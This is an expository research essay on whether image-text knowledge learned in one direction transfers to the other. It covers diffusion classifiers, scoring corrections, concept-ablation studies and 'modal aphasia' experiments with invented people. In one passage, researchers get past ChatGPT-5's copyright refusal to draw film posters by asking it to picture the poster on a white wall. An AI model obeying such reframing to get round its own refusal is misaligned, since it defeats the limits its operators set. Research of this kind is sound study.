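A text-to-image model can't output a name, but with Bayes' rule it can be used to choose one from a list. The best name $w$ for a picture $I$ is the one with the highest $p(I \mid w)\,p(w)$, since $p(I)$ is the same for every candidate. If all the candidates are equally likely beforehand, the best name is the one under which the picture is most probable.

Diffusion models, which generate by removing noise step by step, don't give that probability exactly. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used the denoising error in its place. Their procedure adds noise to the picture and has the model predict the noise once for each candidate name, with that name as the prompt. It repeats this at many noise levels and picks the name with the lowest average error. Writing $E_k$ for the average error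 under name $w_k$, the estimated probability is

$$p(w_k \mid I) \approx \frac{e^{-E_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}}$$

The error varies far less between names than between samples of noise. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, the error varied widely from sample to sample, while the difference in error between the prompts "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees" stayed much steadier. Li and colleagues therefore tested every name on the same noisy copies of the picture.

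With Stable Diffusion 2.0, this gave the following accuracies. The two CLIP-type models had different training data, so the comparison is loose.

| | Pet breeds | Aircraft types | ImageNet (1,000 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, by scoring | 87.3% | 26.4% | 61.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 19.3% | 58.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 94.6% | 42.3% | 76.8% |

Random guessing on ImageNet would be right 0.1% of the time. A breed or an aircraft type is closer to a name than Winoground's captions are, though it isn't an entity in the sense of Halsey Welson, because it has many members that look somewhat different. Training here went from text to image, and the test went from image to text.

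Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a text encoder from CLIP or its open-source counterpart, which had already learned from matching in both directions, so the encoder may explain some of the results. But the method doesn't seem to need an encoder that has already learned to match pictures. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) also tested Imagen, a Google model whose text encoder, T5, learned from text alone. Imagen reached 62.7% on ImageNet and 81.0% on car models. CLIP scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 62.8% on car models with pictures reduced to Imagen's resolution of 64 × 64, and 75.1% and 75.8% with larger ones.

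Li and colleagues also tried a less direct way of reversing the model. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images for each category name, then trained an ordinary image classifier on those images. This classifier was much less accurate than scoring with the same model, getting 18.9% on ImageNet and 31.3% on pet breeds, perhaps because it picked up features of the generated images that real photographs lack.

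The method is slow, however. Identifying one pet's breed takes 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card, even though the program tries each breed only 25 times before concentrating on the best five. Classifying one ImageNet picture takes about 1,000 seconds. Clark and Jaini cut the number of trials up to 1,000-fold by reusing the noise and dropping unlikely candidates early, but they still conclude that the method requires too much computation to be a practical classifier.

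### When scoring works less well

A model that generates better images isn't necessarily better at choosing captions by this method. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the strongest generator, chose the right caption 39% of the time on average, compared with 43% for earlier versions. Diffusion models did well on tasks about the positions of objects, but CLIP usually beat them on other tasks, especially object recognition and counting.

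The models' accuracy depended heavily on which model had generated the images. Jeong and colleagues had each model generate images from prompts, kept those that three annotators all judged correct, and asked the models to pick the original prompt from a list of alternatives. The models did well on their own images, and those that generated images more accurately also chose prompts more accurately (the correlation was 0.77). Accuracy dropped on images from another version of Stable Diffusion, by as much as 38 points for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on scenes with two objects.

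Jeong and colleagues undid part of the damage by changing how much each noise level counts. With very little noise, the model reconstructs the picture almost regardless of the prompt, and with too much it replaces the picture with a new one. The levels in between provide useful evidence about the caption. The model already contained this information, but the standard way of averaging the errors hid it. The researchers learned the weights from 5% of each dataset and used another 5% for validation. On a synthetic test of matching attributes to objects, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 98% with these weights, compared with a baseline of 63%.

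The choice of test portrait could therefore decide the result for Welson. When used for scoring, a model trained to draw her might recognise its own drawing of her but fail on a photograph with different lighting. An experiment should include both kinds of image before anyone concludes that the link is missing.

### Easy pictures and common names

Bayes' rule also shows when a raw score will mislead. To select a portrait for Welson's name, a text-to-image model must compare different pictures, so $p(I)$ no longer cancels. A plain, smooth picture is easier to denoise than a cluttered one, regardless of the prompt.

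Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, found that this effect swamps everything else. Stable Diffusion's raw denoising error was good at choosing a text for an image but performed at chance on every task that required choosing an image for a text. They call this a "modality asymmetry". Their remedy is to subtract the error that the model makes on the same picture with no prompt:

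$$\text{selected image} = \arg\min_{I}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, w)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\right]$$

The corrected score removes the image offset, so it measures how much the text helps with each picture rather than how easy the picture is. With this correction, Stable Diffusion was competitive with CLIP on many tasks.

Captioning models have the opposite problem, because they give $p(w \mid I)$, which already favours common texts. Lin and colleagues showed how strong this preference can be with a benchmark called ARO, in which some wrong captions are the right caption with its words shuffled. The captioning model BLIP chose the correct caption out of five 99.1% of the time when the image was random noise. When the wrong captions are realistic, the same preference can cause errors, because a common caption can score higher than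 an accurate one.

They corrected for it by dividing by how probable the text is in general:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(w \mid I)}{p(w)^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the raw score, which is the best choice if each text is as common in the test as it was in training. Setting $\alpha = 1$ suits a test where every text is equally likely. Lin and colleagues estimated $p(w)$ by giving the model one to three images of random noise and measuring the probability it assigned to the text.

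The correction could matter a lot for names. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a captioning model assigns "Tom Cruise" a probability of 2% and "Halsey Welson" 0.1% when given Welson's portrait, and 1% and 0.001% when given random noise. Cruise has the higher raw score. But the portrait only doubled the probability of his name, while it multiplied the probability of hers by 100, so Welson has the higher corrected score. However, full correction can favour rare texts too much.

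Selecting a picture for a name doesn't require dividing by $p(w)$, since the name is the same for every picture in the gallery. Results on COCO are consistent with this. BLIP's raw captioning score ranked the right image first for 55.6% of captions, slightly better than the 54.8% from its component trained for matching. When choosing a caption for an image, the raw score ranked a right caption first for only 19.7% of images. Dividing by $p(w)$ raised this to 46.2%, still well short of the matching component's 71.9%. BLIP was trained on matching objectives as well as captioning, so it isn't a clean example of one-way training. COCO also has about five captions per image, so the two searches aren't equally hard.

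Lin and colleagues' results on Winoground separate the two effects more clearly. With the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, the correction raised the text score from 36.3% to 44.3% and left the image score at 37.0%. The image score could not change, because dividing by $p(w)$ changes only the name offset.

Assuming that all candidates are equally likely beforehand, the correct scores are:

| | Naming from a list | Selecting from a gallery |
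|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | $p(w \mid I) / p(w)$ | $p(w \mid I)$ |
| Text-to-image model | $p(I \mid w)$ | $p(I \mid w) / p(I)$ |

Without correction, both kinds of model do better at the choice that reverses their training. A captioner is better at choosing among pictures, and an image generator is better at choosing among texts. The reversal curse would suggest the opposite. The models do better in reverse because what they predict stays the same across candidates and only the context changes. A raw gap between naming and selecting can therefore come entirely from the scoring method.

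### A link that can choose but not answer

These results are consistent with the reversal curse. When Stable Diffusion is used to identify a dog's breed by scoring, a separate program runs it in its trained direction, from name to picture, once for every breed on the list, and compares the results. The model never goes from the picture to the name. The same method would probably work on the GPT-3 models that failed to name Daphne Barrington from her description. An experimenter could supply all thirty names from the name-first set and check which one makes the description most probable. Berglund and colleagues ran their probability test in the opposite direction, which the models had not been trained on.

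Using a text-to-image model in reverse also requires a list of candidates. At the ImageNet rate of roughly one second per candidate, the model could score a portrait against the names of 600 invented people in about ten minutes. Scoring one portrait against a million names would take more than eleven days, which is impractical but possible in principle. A quick first pass with a weaker model could shorten this considerably.

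Choosing by score is far harder when the candidates are pictures. To draw Welson this way, a captioning model would have to score every possible portrait and pick the one that best fits her name. MMaDA's image codes allow about $10^{4007}$ images. Another generator could propose candidates for the captioner to rank, but this helps only if one of them happens to look like her.

Li and colleagues suggest that a gradient-based search might avoid the list of candidates, and so the dependence on its length, but they didn't test this. Instead of trying names one at a time, a program would start with some text vector and repeatedly adjust it to make the picture more probable. However, the search might end at a vector that produces Welson's face but doesn't correspond to any name.

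A model can contain a link that is good enough to pick Welson out of 600 people and still have no way of answering "Who is this?". Experiments on reversal should therefore test the two directions separately. For a unified model trained only to draw Welson, scoring her portrait under each of the 600 names tests whether it learned the link in the trained direction. Showing it the portrait and measuring the probability of each name tests the reverse. If the model passes the first test but does no better than the zero-exposure control on the second, the link runs one way. If it fails the first test even on its own drawings, it may never have learned what Welson looks like, so its failure to name her is weak evidence about reversal.

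Selecting the right portrait for a name is weaker evidence of a name-to-image link than the direction of the task suggests. A model trained only to name people can find Welson in a gallery if a program uses it to compute the probability of her name for each portrait. A vision-language model that sees the name and all the portraits in one prompt might do something equivalent internally, by recognising each face and comparing the result with the given name. Neither model would have to recall her face from her name. Only generating an image or describing her from memory requires that.

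## Leaving a concept out of one direction of training

Researchers can test whether knowledge of a concept transfers between understanding and generation by removing the concept from the training data for one of them and comparing the model with a control that never saw it.

The experiments with CLIP and Stable Diffusion couldn't test this because they used finished models whose training data nobody had edited. Researchers who have edited training data deleted colours, shapes and weather icons, but never a name.

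### The Meta experiment

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* uses a 2.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts text token by token and generates images by flow matching. Text and image tokens share the attention layers but have separate feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. A frozen SigLIP-2 encoder, a matching model similar to CLIP, turns each picture into 256 vectors, which the transformer reads when it answers a question. To generate an image, the transformer produces vectors of the same kind, and a decoder converts them to pixels. The model therefore has partly separate pathways for text and images, but not for understanding and generation.

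The coloured solids come from an extended version of CLEVR, an existing set of rendered scenes. The experimenters rendered about a million scenes with one to seven objects each, in eight colours and eight shapes. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote a detailed and a brief caption for every scene. The experimenters used each caption both as the text to produce from the picture and as the prompt for drawing it. For the understanding data, a program also wrote one to three questions per scene from the renderer's records, so the answers are reliable.

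Each run left out one concept. To remove yellow from the generation data, the experimenters dropped every scene that contained a yellow object. To remove it from the understanding data, they dropped every caption, question and answer that mentioned it. They then gave the model 100 prompts that asked for the missing concept, or 100 questions whose correct answer was the missing concept. Qwen3-VL-8B judged whether each drawing had the correct colour, shape or other attribute, answering yes or no.

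| Missing concept | Drawing it, after learning it only from understanding data | Answering with it, after learning it only from generation data |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (such as yellow, red) | Same as control | Same as control |
| Shape (such as sphere, cylinder) | Same as control | Same as control |
| Spatial relation (such as front-left) | Better than control | Almost the same as control |
| Size (large) | Better than control | Almost the same as control |
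| Count (four or more objects) | Better than control | Slightly better than control |

For colours and shapes, almost none of the possible gain transferred in either direction. A model could learn to recognise yellow objects and to draw triangles in the seven other colours, yet be no better at drawing a yellow triangle than a model that had never trained on yellow.

The study attributes this to a mismatch between generation, which needs dense, pixel-level representations, and understanding, which needs sparse, semantic ones. But its model used the same SigLIP-2 vectors to read and draw pictures, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. SigLIP-2 had also already been trained on captioned web images, so it could presumably represent yellow well. The model seems to have lacked training in getting from the word to those vectors, as one would expect from the prediction-target account.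 The result is weaker evidence about Wang and Sun's account, because the model had only seven other colours and seven other shapes from which to learn how the two directions relate.

### Is a name more like "yellow" or more like "front-left"?

Relations, size and count did transfer in part from understanding to generation. This may be partly because the remaining data contains similar cases. For example, a model that has never drawn anything at the front-left has still drawn things at the front-right and the behind-left. But the control had been trained to draw those too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the understanding data taught the model how the missing case relates to the others, and the model could then draw it by adjusting something it could already draw.

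The name "Halsey Welson" contains no information about her eyes or hairline, and learning the other 599 invented people wouldn't help the model infer them. In that respect a name is more like "yellow" than "front-left". If the colour results carry over to people, a unified model trained only to name Welson would draw her no better than a model that had never encountered her, except for whatever the name suggests about sex or nationality.

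The study used one random seed, so each result comes from a single training run. With 100 test items per run and scores near 50%, two models must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming their scores are independent. The small gain on count could therefore be noise, and the study could have missed a five-point transfer for colours or shapes.

The question-answering test has another problem, which I think matters more for names. A model trained without yellow in its understanding data has seen many colour questions, none with the answer yellow, so it learns to pick from the other seven colours. The control learns this too, so both could score near zero even if one of them had a weak link between the colour and the word. Comparing the probability that each model gives to "yellow" would be more sensitive. The same applies to a model trained to name 599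 people and then asked for a 600th name.

The study found a similar asymmetry on ordinary photographs. The experimenters held one kind of data at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion tokens of another. Extra understanding data clearly improved image generation, while extra generation data left understanding roughly unchanged. They found the same pattern with three other ways of representing images, including one that uses different representations for understanding and generation. However, these tests measure general ability, so a better score on prompts such as "two objects side by side" doesn't show whether the model learned to draw a particular thing that it had previously only recognised.

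### What remains after a failed test

A model that can't answer with "yellow" may still have learned something about yellow that would help it later. The Meta study tested this for two colours and two shapes. The experimenters took the models with one-sided gaps and the control, trained each for another 2,000 steps on mixed data that now included the missing concept, and measured accuracy every 200 steps. A model with useful hidden knowledge should catch up faster than the control.

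Models that had already drawn the concept caught up faster than the control at answering questions about it. Their accuracy averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher over the recovery period, depending on the concept. In the other direction, models that had already recognised red or yellow objects had almost no head start in drawing them, and those that had recognised spheres or cylinders had only a small one.

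This result is odd because it reverses the asymmetry. Understanding data helped the model draw relations and sizes straight away. Generation data gave no immediate help with colours and shapes, yet it was generation data that made later learning faster. The study's explanation is that drawing forces a model to learn fine visual detail, which becomes useful once the model has some examples of how to describe it.

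That may be right, but the head start could have other sources. A model that has drawn yellow objects has also read the word "yellow" in thousands of prompts, so it may represent the word better. It has practised producing yellow surfaces, and it may have learned a link between the word and those surfaces. Only that link would be a hidden version of the reversed link.

Researchers should be able to separate these by using invented people. They could train one model to draw Welson from her name, and another to draw the same portrait from prompts without her name, while learning the name from unrelated text. Then they could teach both to say "Halsey Welson" when shown the portrait. If the two models learned equally fast, the head start would have come from familiarity with the face and the name separately. If the first model learned faster, some of the link it had learned between the name and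 the face must have carried over.

### Restoring a rare attribute

The Meta results suggest that generation data does little for understanding until the model also gets some understanding data. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this, because it reports that generation data can restore an attribute that the understanding data had mostly left out.

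Zhang and colleagues built two datasets. SmartWatch contains rendered watch faces that show the time, a weather icon and a battery level, with the positions of the icon and the battery display also varying. CelebA contains real photographs of celebrities, which they used with seven yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person has black hair or wears a hat. The training and test questions were about these attributes, not the celebrities' names. For each dataset, the default training set had 60,000 questions, 60,000 captions to produce and 60,000 images to generate.

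All the models used the language model Vicuna-7B, but they differed in how they represented input and output images. Each representation was either SigLIP vectors, which mostly capture what an image shows, or codes from a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a sequence of discrete symbols. Two of the four combinations used the same representation for input and output.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues made the weather rare in SmartWatch's understanding data but left the generation data unchanged. No caption in the understanding data mentioned the weather, and it appeared in the questions with a probability of 0.05. Models trained only on understanding data had trouble identifying the weather, while models also trained on generation data did much better. The gain was smaller when the battery level was the rare attribute. Models that read images as SigLIP vectors still improved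 substantially, but those that read VQ-VAE codes improved much less.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to read the weather from the vector for the part of the image containing the weather icon, taken just before it entered the language model. The classifier was right 100% of the time, even for the models that had failed to identify the weather. Those models had the information but hadn't learned to use it. Drawing the icons in response to weather words apparently helped the language model connect the icons with the words. Some transfer between the two directions remained when each had its own small adapter for feeding image vectors into the language model, so sharing the adapter wasn't necessary.

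### Distorting the input

Zhang and colleagues noticed that transfer was usually stronger when a model took in and generated images in the same vector space. To test whether the shared space was the cause, they applied a random affine transformation (a fixed linear map plus a shift) to the image vectors entering the language model. The transformation is reversible, so it loses no information, but the input vectors no longer match the output vectors.

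Models trained only on understanding performed about as well with the distorted vectors as before. The SigLIP version went from 76.6% to 78.2% on SmartWatch questions and from 87.0% to 87.3% on CelebA, while the VQ-VAE version went from 80.5% to 78.9% and from 63.8% to 63.3%. Models trained in both directions got worse at both answering questions and generating images, in some cases falling below models trained on one task alone. Lost information doesn't explain this drop, since the understanding-only models could still use the distorted vectors. The drop seems to come from the mismatch between the model's visual inputs and outputs.

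I would not conclude that a shared space is strictly required, though. In the Meta study, understanding data improved drawing even when the model used one representation for reading and another for drawing. The amount of training may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained for a single pass over 180,000 examples, with a light form of fine-tuning for the language model. A network can in principle learn to undo a reversible distortion, and a model trained on billions of tokens has a much better chance of doing so.

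### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The 5% is the most obvious explanation. If the stated probability applies to each of the 60,000 questions, about 3,000 of them still asked about the weather, compared with 12,000 in the normal data. The Meta study removed the concept completely and found no transfer from drawing colours and shapes. It then found that this training gave the model a head start once it was fine-tuned on some examples in the missing direction. Zhang and colleagues in effect ran only the second part of that experiment, since their 3,000 questions could have served the same purpose as Meta's fine-tuning.

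*OmniTaskonomy* (Ge, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also supports this reading. The study trained BAGEL, a unified model, on puzzles that it could answer with either a picture or text. In one puzzle, the model sees an image cut into shuffled pieces and has to either generate the reassembled image or write down the correct order of the pieces. Both versions start from a picture, so neither is the reverse of the other in the sense that matters for names. But the experiment measures fairly precisely how much practice at generating images helps when text examples are scarce.

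Training first on picture answers greatly reduced the number of text examples the model needed. For the shuffled pieces, 3,000 text examples after the picture training matched 10,000 alone. In a second puzzle, putting different zoom levels of an image in order, 100,000 examples with picture answers followed by 1,000 with text answers gave about the same accuracy as 10,000 with text answers alone. The picture training helped most when there were few text examples. It helped less, or less reliably, when Ge and colleagues froze the parameters that the two tasks share, which suggests that the benefit passes through those parameters.

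Ge and colleagues also found that the order of training mattered. Training on image generation first worked well, but when they mixed generation and understanding data from the start, adding more generation data brought no consistent gain. Zhang and colleagues mixed the data from the start and still got their effect, so training on generation first isn't always necessary. But when they held understanding data at 120,000 examples, adding generation data often helped at first and then stopped helping or did harm. For the model that took in images as SigLIP vectors and generated them as VQ-VAE codes, adding generation data could make it worse at answering questions about CelebA faces.

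The studies also differ in more than the amount of exposure. In the Meta study, the model was trained on colour questions with seven of the eight possible answers, which would have made it less likely to give the eighth. Zhang and colleagues made weather questions as a whole rare, which didn't teach their models to prefer "cloudy" and "rainy" over "sunny". Vicuna-7B had also seen and written all of these words many times before it was trained on any watch faces. Both differences would make the weather easier to recover than yellow.

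Differences in visual space are a less convincing explanation. Meta's model used the same SigLIP-2 vectors to read and draw images, which Zhang and colleagues consider the favourable condition, yet colours and shapes still didn't transfer.

The SmartWatch experiment lacks a control, which makes its result harder to interpret. The models that recovered the weather had been trained to generate all 60,000 images, while the comparison models had been trained to generate none. The first group therefore had 50% more training on the same kind of watch face, and some of the improvement might have come from greater familiarity with watches. Measuring how much would require training a third model on generation data that never mentions or shows the weather, as the Meta study's control does for yellow.

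Combining the two designs would settle most of this. For Welson, researchers could train several models to draw her and give each a different number of examples of naming her, say 0, 1, 10 and 100. A matching set of models would get the same naming examples without learning to draw her. I would guess that the two sets would be about equally bad with no naming examples, and that the models trained to draw her would do better than the others as examples were added. That would mean that the link doesn't reverse by itself, but that learning it in one direction reduces the number of examples needed to learn the other.

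### Supplying the missing direction

If a model learns to link images and text mostly in the direction it was trained on, the obvious remedy is to train it in the other direction too, using captions as prompts for images. Zhang and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that couldn't generate images. They added the parts it needed to do so and included 350,000 reversed image–caption pairs in its normal training. They trained two versions, one to produce CLIP vectors and the other to produce VQ-VAE codes.

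The version with CLIP vectors went from 30.6 to 34.4 on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, and from 33.3 to 36.2 on MMStar, a test designed so that the questions can't be answered without the image. The version with VQ-VAE codes went from 54.4 to 58.1 on VizWiz, a test made of blind people's questions about their own photographs. Most other gains were about two points or less. The scores for the original model come from a published report rather than a new run, and the modified models had more training data, so the change of direction may not account for all of the improvement.

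None of this tests whether a model that can draw a particular person can also name them. MME comes closest, since some of its yes-or-no questions ask whether a pictured celebrity or landmark has a given name. It is also the only benchmark on which both versions got worse, from 1,510.7 to 1,506.4 and 1,476.6. But the score combines many kinds of question, so the drop can't be attributed to the naming questions.

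Another approach leaves captions out. Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, trained unified models to redraw a picture from the vectors that their own image encoder produced for it. They call the method RecA. The input combines a fixed instruction, such as "Describe the image in detail", with the encoder's vectors $h_v$, and the original image $I$ is the target:

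$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RecA}} = \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\text{instruction}, h_v),\, I\big)$$

The motivating example is yellow broccoli. Unified models can often recognise it in a picture, but draw green broccoli when asked for yellow. Captions rarely mention that broccoli is green, so a model trained on captions can come to associate the word "broccoli" with green. The encoder's vectors include such details even when captions omit them.

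The method raised scores on GenEval, which checks simple properties of generated scenes, for all four models that Xie and colleagues tried. It also raised scores on WISE, whose prompts depend on world knowledge, for three of them.

| | GenEval before | GenEval after | WISE before | WISE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 66.2 | 72.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| OpenUni | 61.9 | 74.1 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Harmon | 72.9 | 85.7 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
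| BAGEL | 78.8 | 82.4 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Harmon, one of the two models that learned to draw Welson, improved most at positioning objects (44.9 to 75.7) and giving each object the right colour (51.1 to 76.6). Its counting score rose by less than three points. The extra training took only 27 GPU-hours.

These are large gains for so little training, but they wouldn't necessarily help with a name. The model has already drawn from prompts containing "yellow" and "broccoli", and only has trouble combining them. Suppose a model has learned to name Welson but has never drawn her. Naming taught it to go from the encoder's vectors to her name, and reconstruction would teach it to go from the same vectors to her portrait. At test time it gets only the name, and neither kind of training has taught it to get from the name to the vectors, so it would have no way to connect the name to her face.

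Text–image auto-encoding closes part of this gap. The model writes a caption for a picture and then redraws the picture from the caption alone, so it practices both directions on the same image. Names are a problem here too. At the start, "Halsey Welson" is useless as a caption, because the part of the model that draws can't yet connect the name to her appearance. A detailed description of her hair, eyes and clothes would produce a much better drawing, so the training would reward the model for describing her and might even discourage it from using her name.

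Cycle-consistent self-training can start from the name instead. The model draws a picture for the name, then tries to recover the name from the picture, and training rewards it when the two names match. How well this could work depends on which direction the model has already learned. If it can draw Welson but can't name her, it can generate any number of labelled portraits and train on them in reverse, from picture to name. This is much like reversing a sentence in the text experiments, except that the model generates the extra data. But it might learn to recognise its own drawings and not photographs, which may be what went wrong with the classifier that Li and colleagues trained on generated images.

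If the model can name Welson but can't draw her, it gets no reward from the cycle until it happens to draw a face that its own naming side labels as Welson. It might also earn the reward without drawing a likeness, for instance by writing her name across the picture. A test on names would therefore need a separate judge and, ideally, photographs or portraits that the model had no part in making.

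## Trained to draw from a name, asked to describe in words

The models that learned to draw Halsey Welson from her name could hardly describe her appearance in words. Aerni and colleagues call this failure modal aphasia, after the medical term for losing the ability to produce or understand language. They looked for it first in a commercial product and then in two open models that they trained.

### Nine film posters

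Famous film posters suit this test because training data probably contains many images of them but few detailed descriptions. Aerni and colleagues chose nine, including those for *The Matrix*, *Inception* and *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw each poster and, in a separate conversation, to describe it in detail. ChatGPT-5 often refused to draw posters on copyright grounds, so they gave it a picture of a white wall and asked what the poster would look like hanging there. They also checked that it hadn't searched the web.

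The researchers used another model, Claude Opus 4.1, to grade the pictures and descriptions by the same standard. It compared each one with the original poster and noted what was right, wrong, missing or invented. It then merged the notes into one checklist per poster and graded both outputs against it. The researchers repeated this three times for each poster and corrected the results by hand. One *Harry Potter* checklist has 13 things that should be there, such as Harry holding the Sword of Gryffindor, and four that shouldn't, such as Snape.

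On average, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the pictures about 6%. In the *Harry Potter* description, Harry holds a wand instead of the sword, and he shares the poster with Snape, Dumbledore, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of whom is on the original. Adding up the nine posters in one grading run gives these counts:

| | Pictures | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Required detail missing | 3 of 122 | 19 of 122 |
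| Required detail wrong | 3 of 122 | 24 of 122 |
| Invented detail present | 0 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The last row is biased against whichever side invented more, because its 21 "should not be there" entries came from inventions that Claude had already found in the outputs. Without that row, the descriptions still failed 35% of the requirements and the pictures 5%. Counting omissions as errors is also debatable, because the prompt told ChatGPT-5 not to mention anything that isn't on the poster, which may have made it leave out details it was unsure of. But counting only wrong details, the descriptions still had 24 errors and the pictures 3.

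The gap seems real for these posters, but the study can't show how common it is. Aerni and colleagues deliberately picked posters that ChatGPT-5 had memorised well, and when it produced several pictures, they kept the most accurate. They left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4 because none could reproduce the posters. This selection makes sense for showing that modal aphasia exists, since a model that can't draw a poster can't have it. But it creates the same problem as testing GPT-4 only on celebrities whose parents it could already name.

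Nobody outside OpenAI knows how ChatGPT-5 draws, either. If it hands the request to a separate image model, that model may have learned what the poster looks like while the model writing the description hasn't, which would make the gap unsurprising. Aerni and colleagues argue that ChatGPT-5's ability to edit a picture accurately over several messages suggests that images and text share a representation, but this evidence is indirect at best. The figures are for the August 2025 web version and shouldn't be applied to later models.

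### Six hundred invented people

The experiment with Welson avoids most of these problems. Aerni and colleagues used Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion). Janus-Pro produces a picture as a sequence of image codes, while Harmon fills in continuous image vectors over several steps, so a failure in both is unlikely to be caused by one particular method of generating images.

The portraits cover every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessory options, for a total of 4 × 6 × 5 × 5 = 600 people. The researchers chose ages, skin tones and face shapes at random, and paired the faces with random first names and surnames from American records. Since each combination occurs exactly once, Welson's hair colour gives no clue to her eye colour. A model that guesses would be right about 20% of the time on average.

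After training, Janus-Pro and Harmon drew portraits, and another vision-language model identified the four attributes in each one. To test descriptions, the researchers gave each trained model a name and asked one multiple-choice question per attribute, listing every possible value.

The portraits mostly had the right attributes, but the written answers were only about a third as accurate, barely above guessing. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model three times and used 2,400 questions per model. Being good at drawing an attribute didn't make a model good at describing it. Janus-Pro, for example, drew hair more accurately than eyes, but its answers about both were close to guesses. Only Harmon's answers about accessories were clearly better than chance.

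Training changed only the language backbone, which also generates the text answers, while the image encoders and decoders stayed frozen. Everything the model learned about Welson's face must therefore be stored in the same network that failed to describe it. This rules out an explanation that is still possible for ChatGPT-5, that the picture is stored in an image component the text side can't access.

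Training scored only the pictures the model produced after Welson's name. The backbone could learn to produce those without changing what it writes after her name, even though the same weights do both. This is expected under the prediction-target account, since "green" was never the target when the model read "Halsey Welson". The backbone therefore need not have a single concept of Welson that it can't put into words.

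The comparison also favoured the text side in several ways. The questions were multiple choice, so the model could guess correctly by luck and only had to recognise the right value rather than produce it. Aerni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to match any answer that wasn't a single letter to one of the options, and they dropped answers it couldn't match instead of marking them wrong. They expect open-ended descriptions to be even less accurate.

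Training on pictures doesn't seem to have damaged the models' ability to answer questions in general. On tinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge, both models did slightly better after learning the faces. Harmon went from 43.0% to 45.7% and Janus-Pro from 44.9% to 46.7%, although here too the researchers dropped answers they couldn't interpret.

Harmon was already poor at text, so Aerni and colleagues gave it an easier version of the task. They replaced the person's name with a written description of the portrait, translated the attribute values into German so that the model couldn't just match words, and asked the same questions. Harmon did badly but clearly better than chance, whereas with only the name it scored close to chance. Its weak text ability can therefore explain only part of its failure.

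### Made-up words for shapes and colours

A model might memorise each portrait as a whole, without learning which part is the hair or the eyes. To test whether that was the problem, Aerni and colleagues made 840 abstract images, each with one of seven shapes, six background colours, five patterns and four positions. Every shape, colour, pattern and position had its own invented word (a triangle was a "leamasifer"), and each prompt combined four of these words.

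The researchers trained the models on 672 combinations and held back the other 168. Both models drew the held-back combinations accurately, so the models had learned what each word contributes to a picture. But when asked which real word an invented one stood for, they again did badly. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but on questions about position it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about shape, it scored about 23%, compared with 14% for guessing.

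These text scores come from very few questions. The researchers asked each model once about every invented word, seven for shapes and four for positions, which makes 21 and 12 questions across the three training runs. The 23% score on shapes is about five right answers out of 21. Guessing would average three, and would get at least five about one time in six. "Below chance" on positions could mean two right answers instead of three. The results show that the models described the concepts much worse than they drew them, but not that shapes are easier to describe than positions.

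The invented colour words show most clearly that the model lacks a connection between the new word and the ordinary one. Janus-Pro could already draw something red on request and recognise red in a picture, and training taught it to produce the same colour for an invented word. To answer the question, it only had to connect the invented word to "red", but it usually failed to do so.

One practical consequence is that a safeguard trained in one modality may not cover the other.

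### A different question from the reversed one

Both tests give the model a name, and they differ only in that one asks for a picture and the other for words, so comparing them doesn't test a strict reversal. Aerni and colleagues nevertheless think modal aphasia and the reversal curse have a similar cause. Training data tends to contain one form of a fact far more often than another. For example, a website is more likely to show a film's title next to its poster than next to a written description of the poster.

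That explanation is plausible, but one failure could still occur without the other. Describing Welson from memory takes two steps, from her name to her appearance and from her appearance to words. The model can do each step separately, because it has learned to draw her and could already describe pictures. Naming her takes one step, from her face to her name, and training never scored the model on that step. A model could learn to join the two steps for describing and still be unable to name anyone. A model trained to name Welson's portrait might also be unable to describe her when given only her name.

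So we can't tell from the near-chance descriptions whether Janus-Pro or Harmon could have named the portraits. Aerni and colleagues didn't test this in the main experiments or the appendices. This test would be easy to add, since they have released their data and code, and the original model, before it learned any faces, could serve as the zero-exposure control.

The closest later experiment is in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026). It trained three unified models, Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL, on image-text pairs in one direction only, then tested them in both. It used about 100 pairs, with a fifth set aside for testing. Some pairs taught the model things it had got wrong, while others deliberately changed the label of a familiar object, for instance from "microwave oven" to "rice cooker".

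With the changed labels, training in one direction had almost no effect on the other. Training from image to text sharply raised scores on questions about images, to 0.62 for BAGEL and 0.56 for OmniGen2, but hardly changed what the models drew. Training Show-o from text to image brought its drawing score to 0.89 but left its answers about images nearly unchanged.

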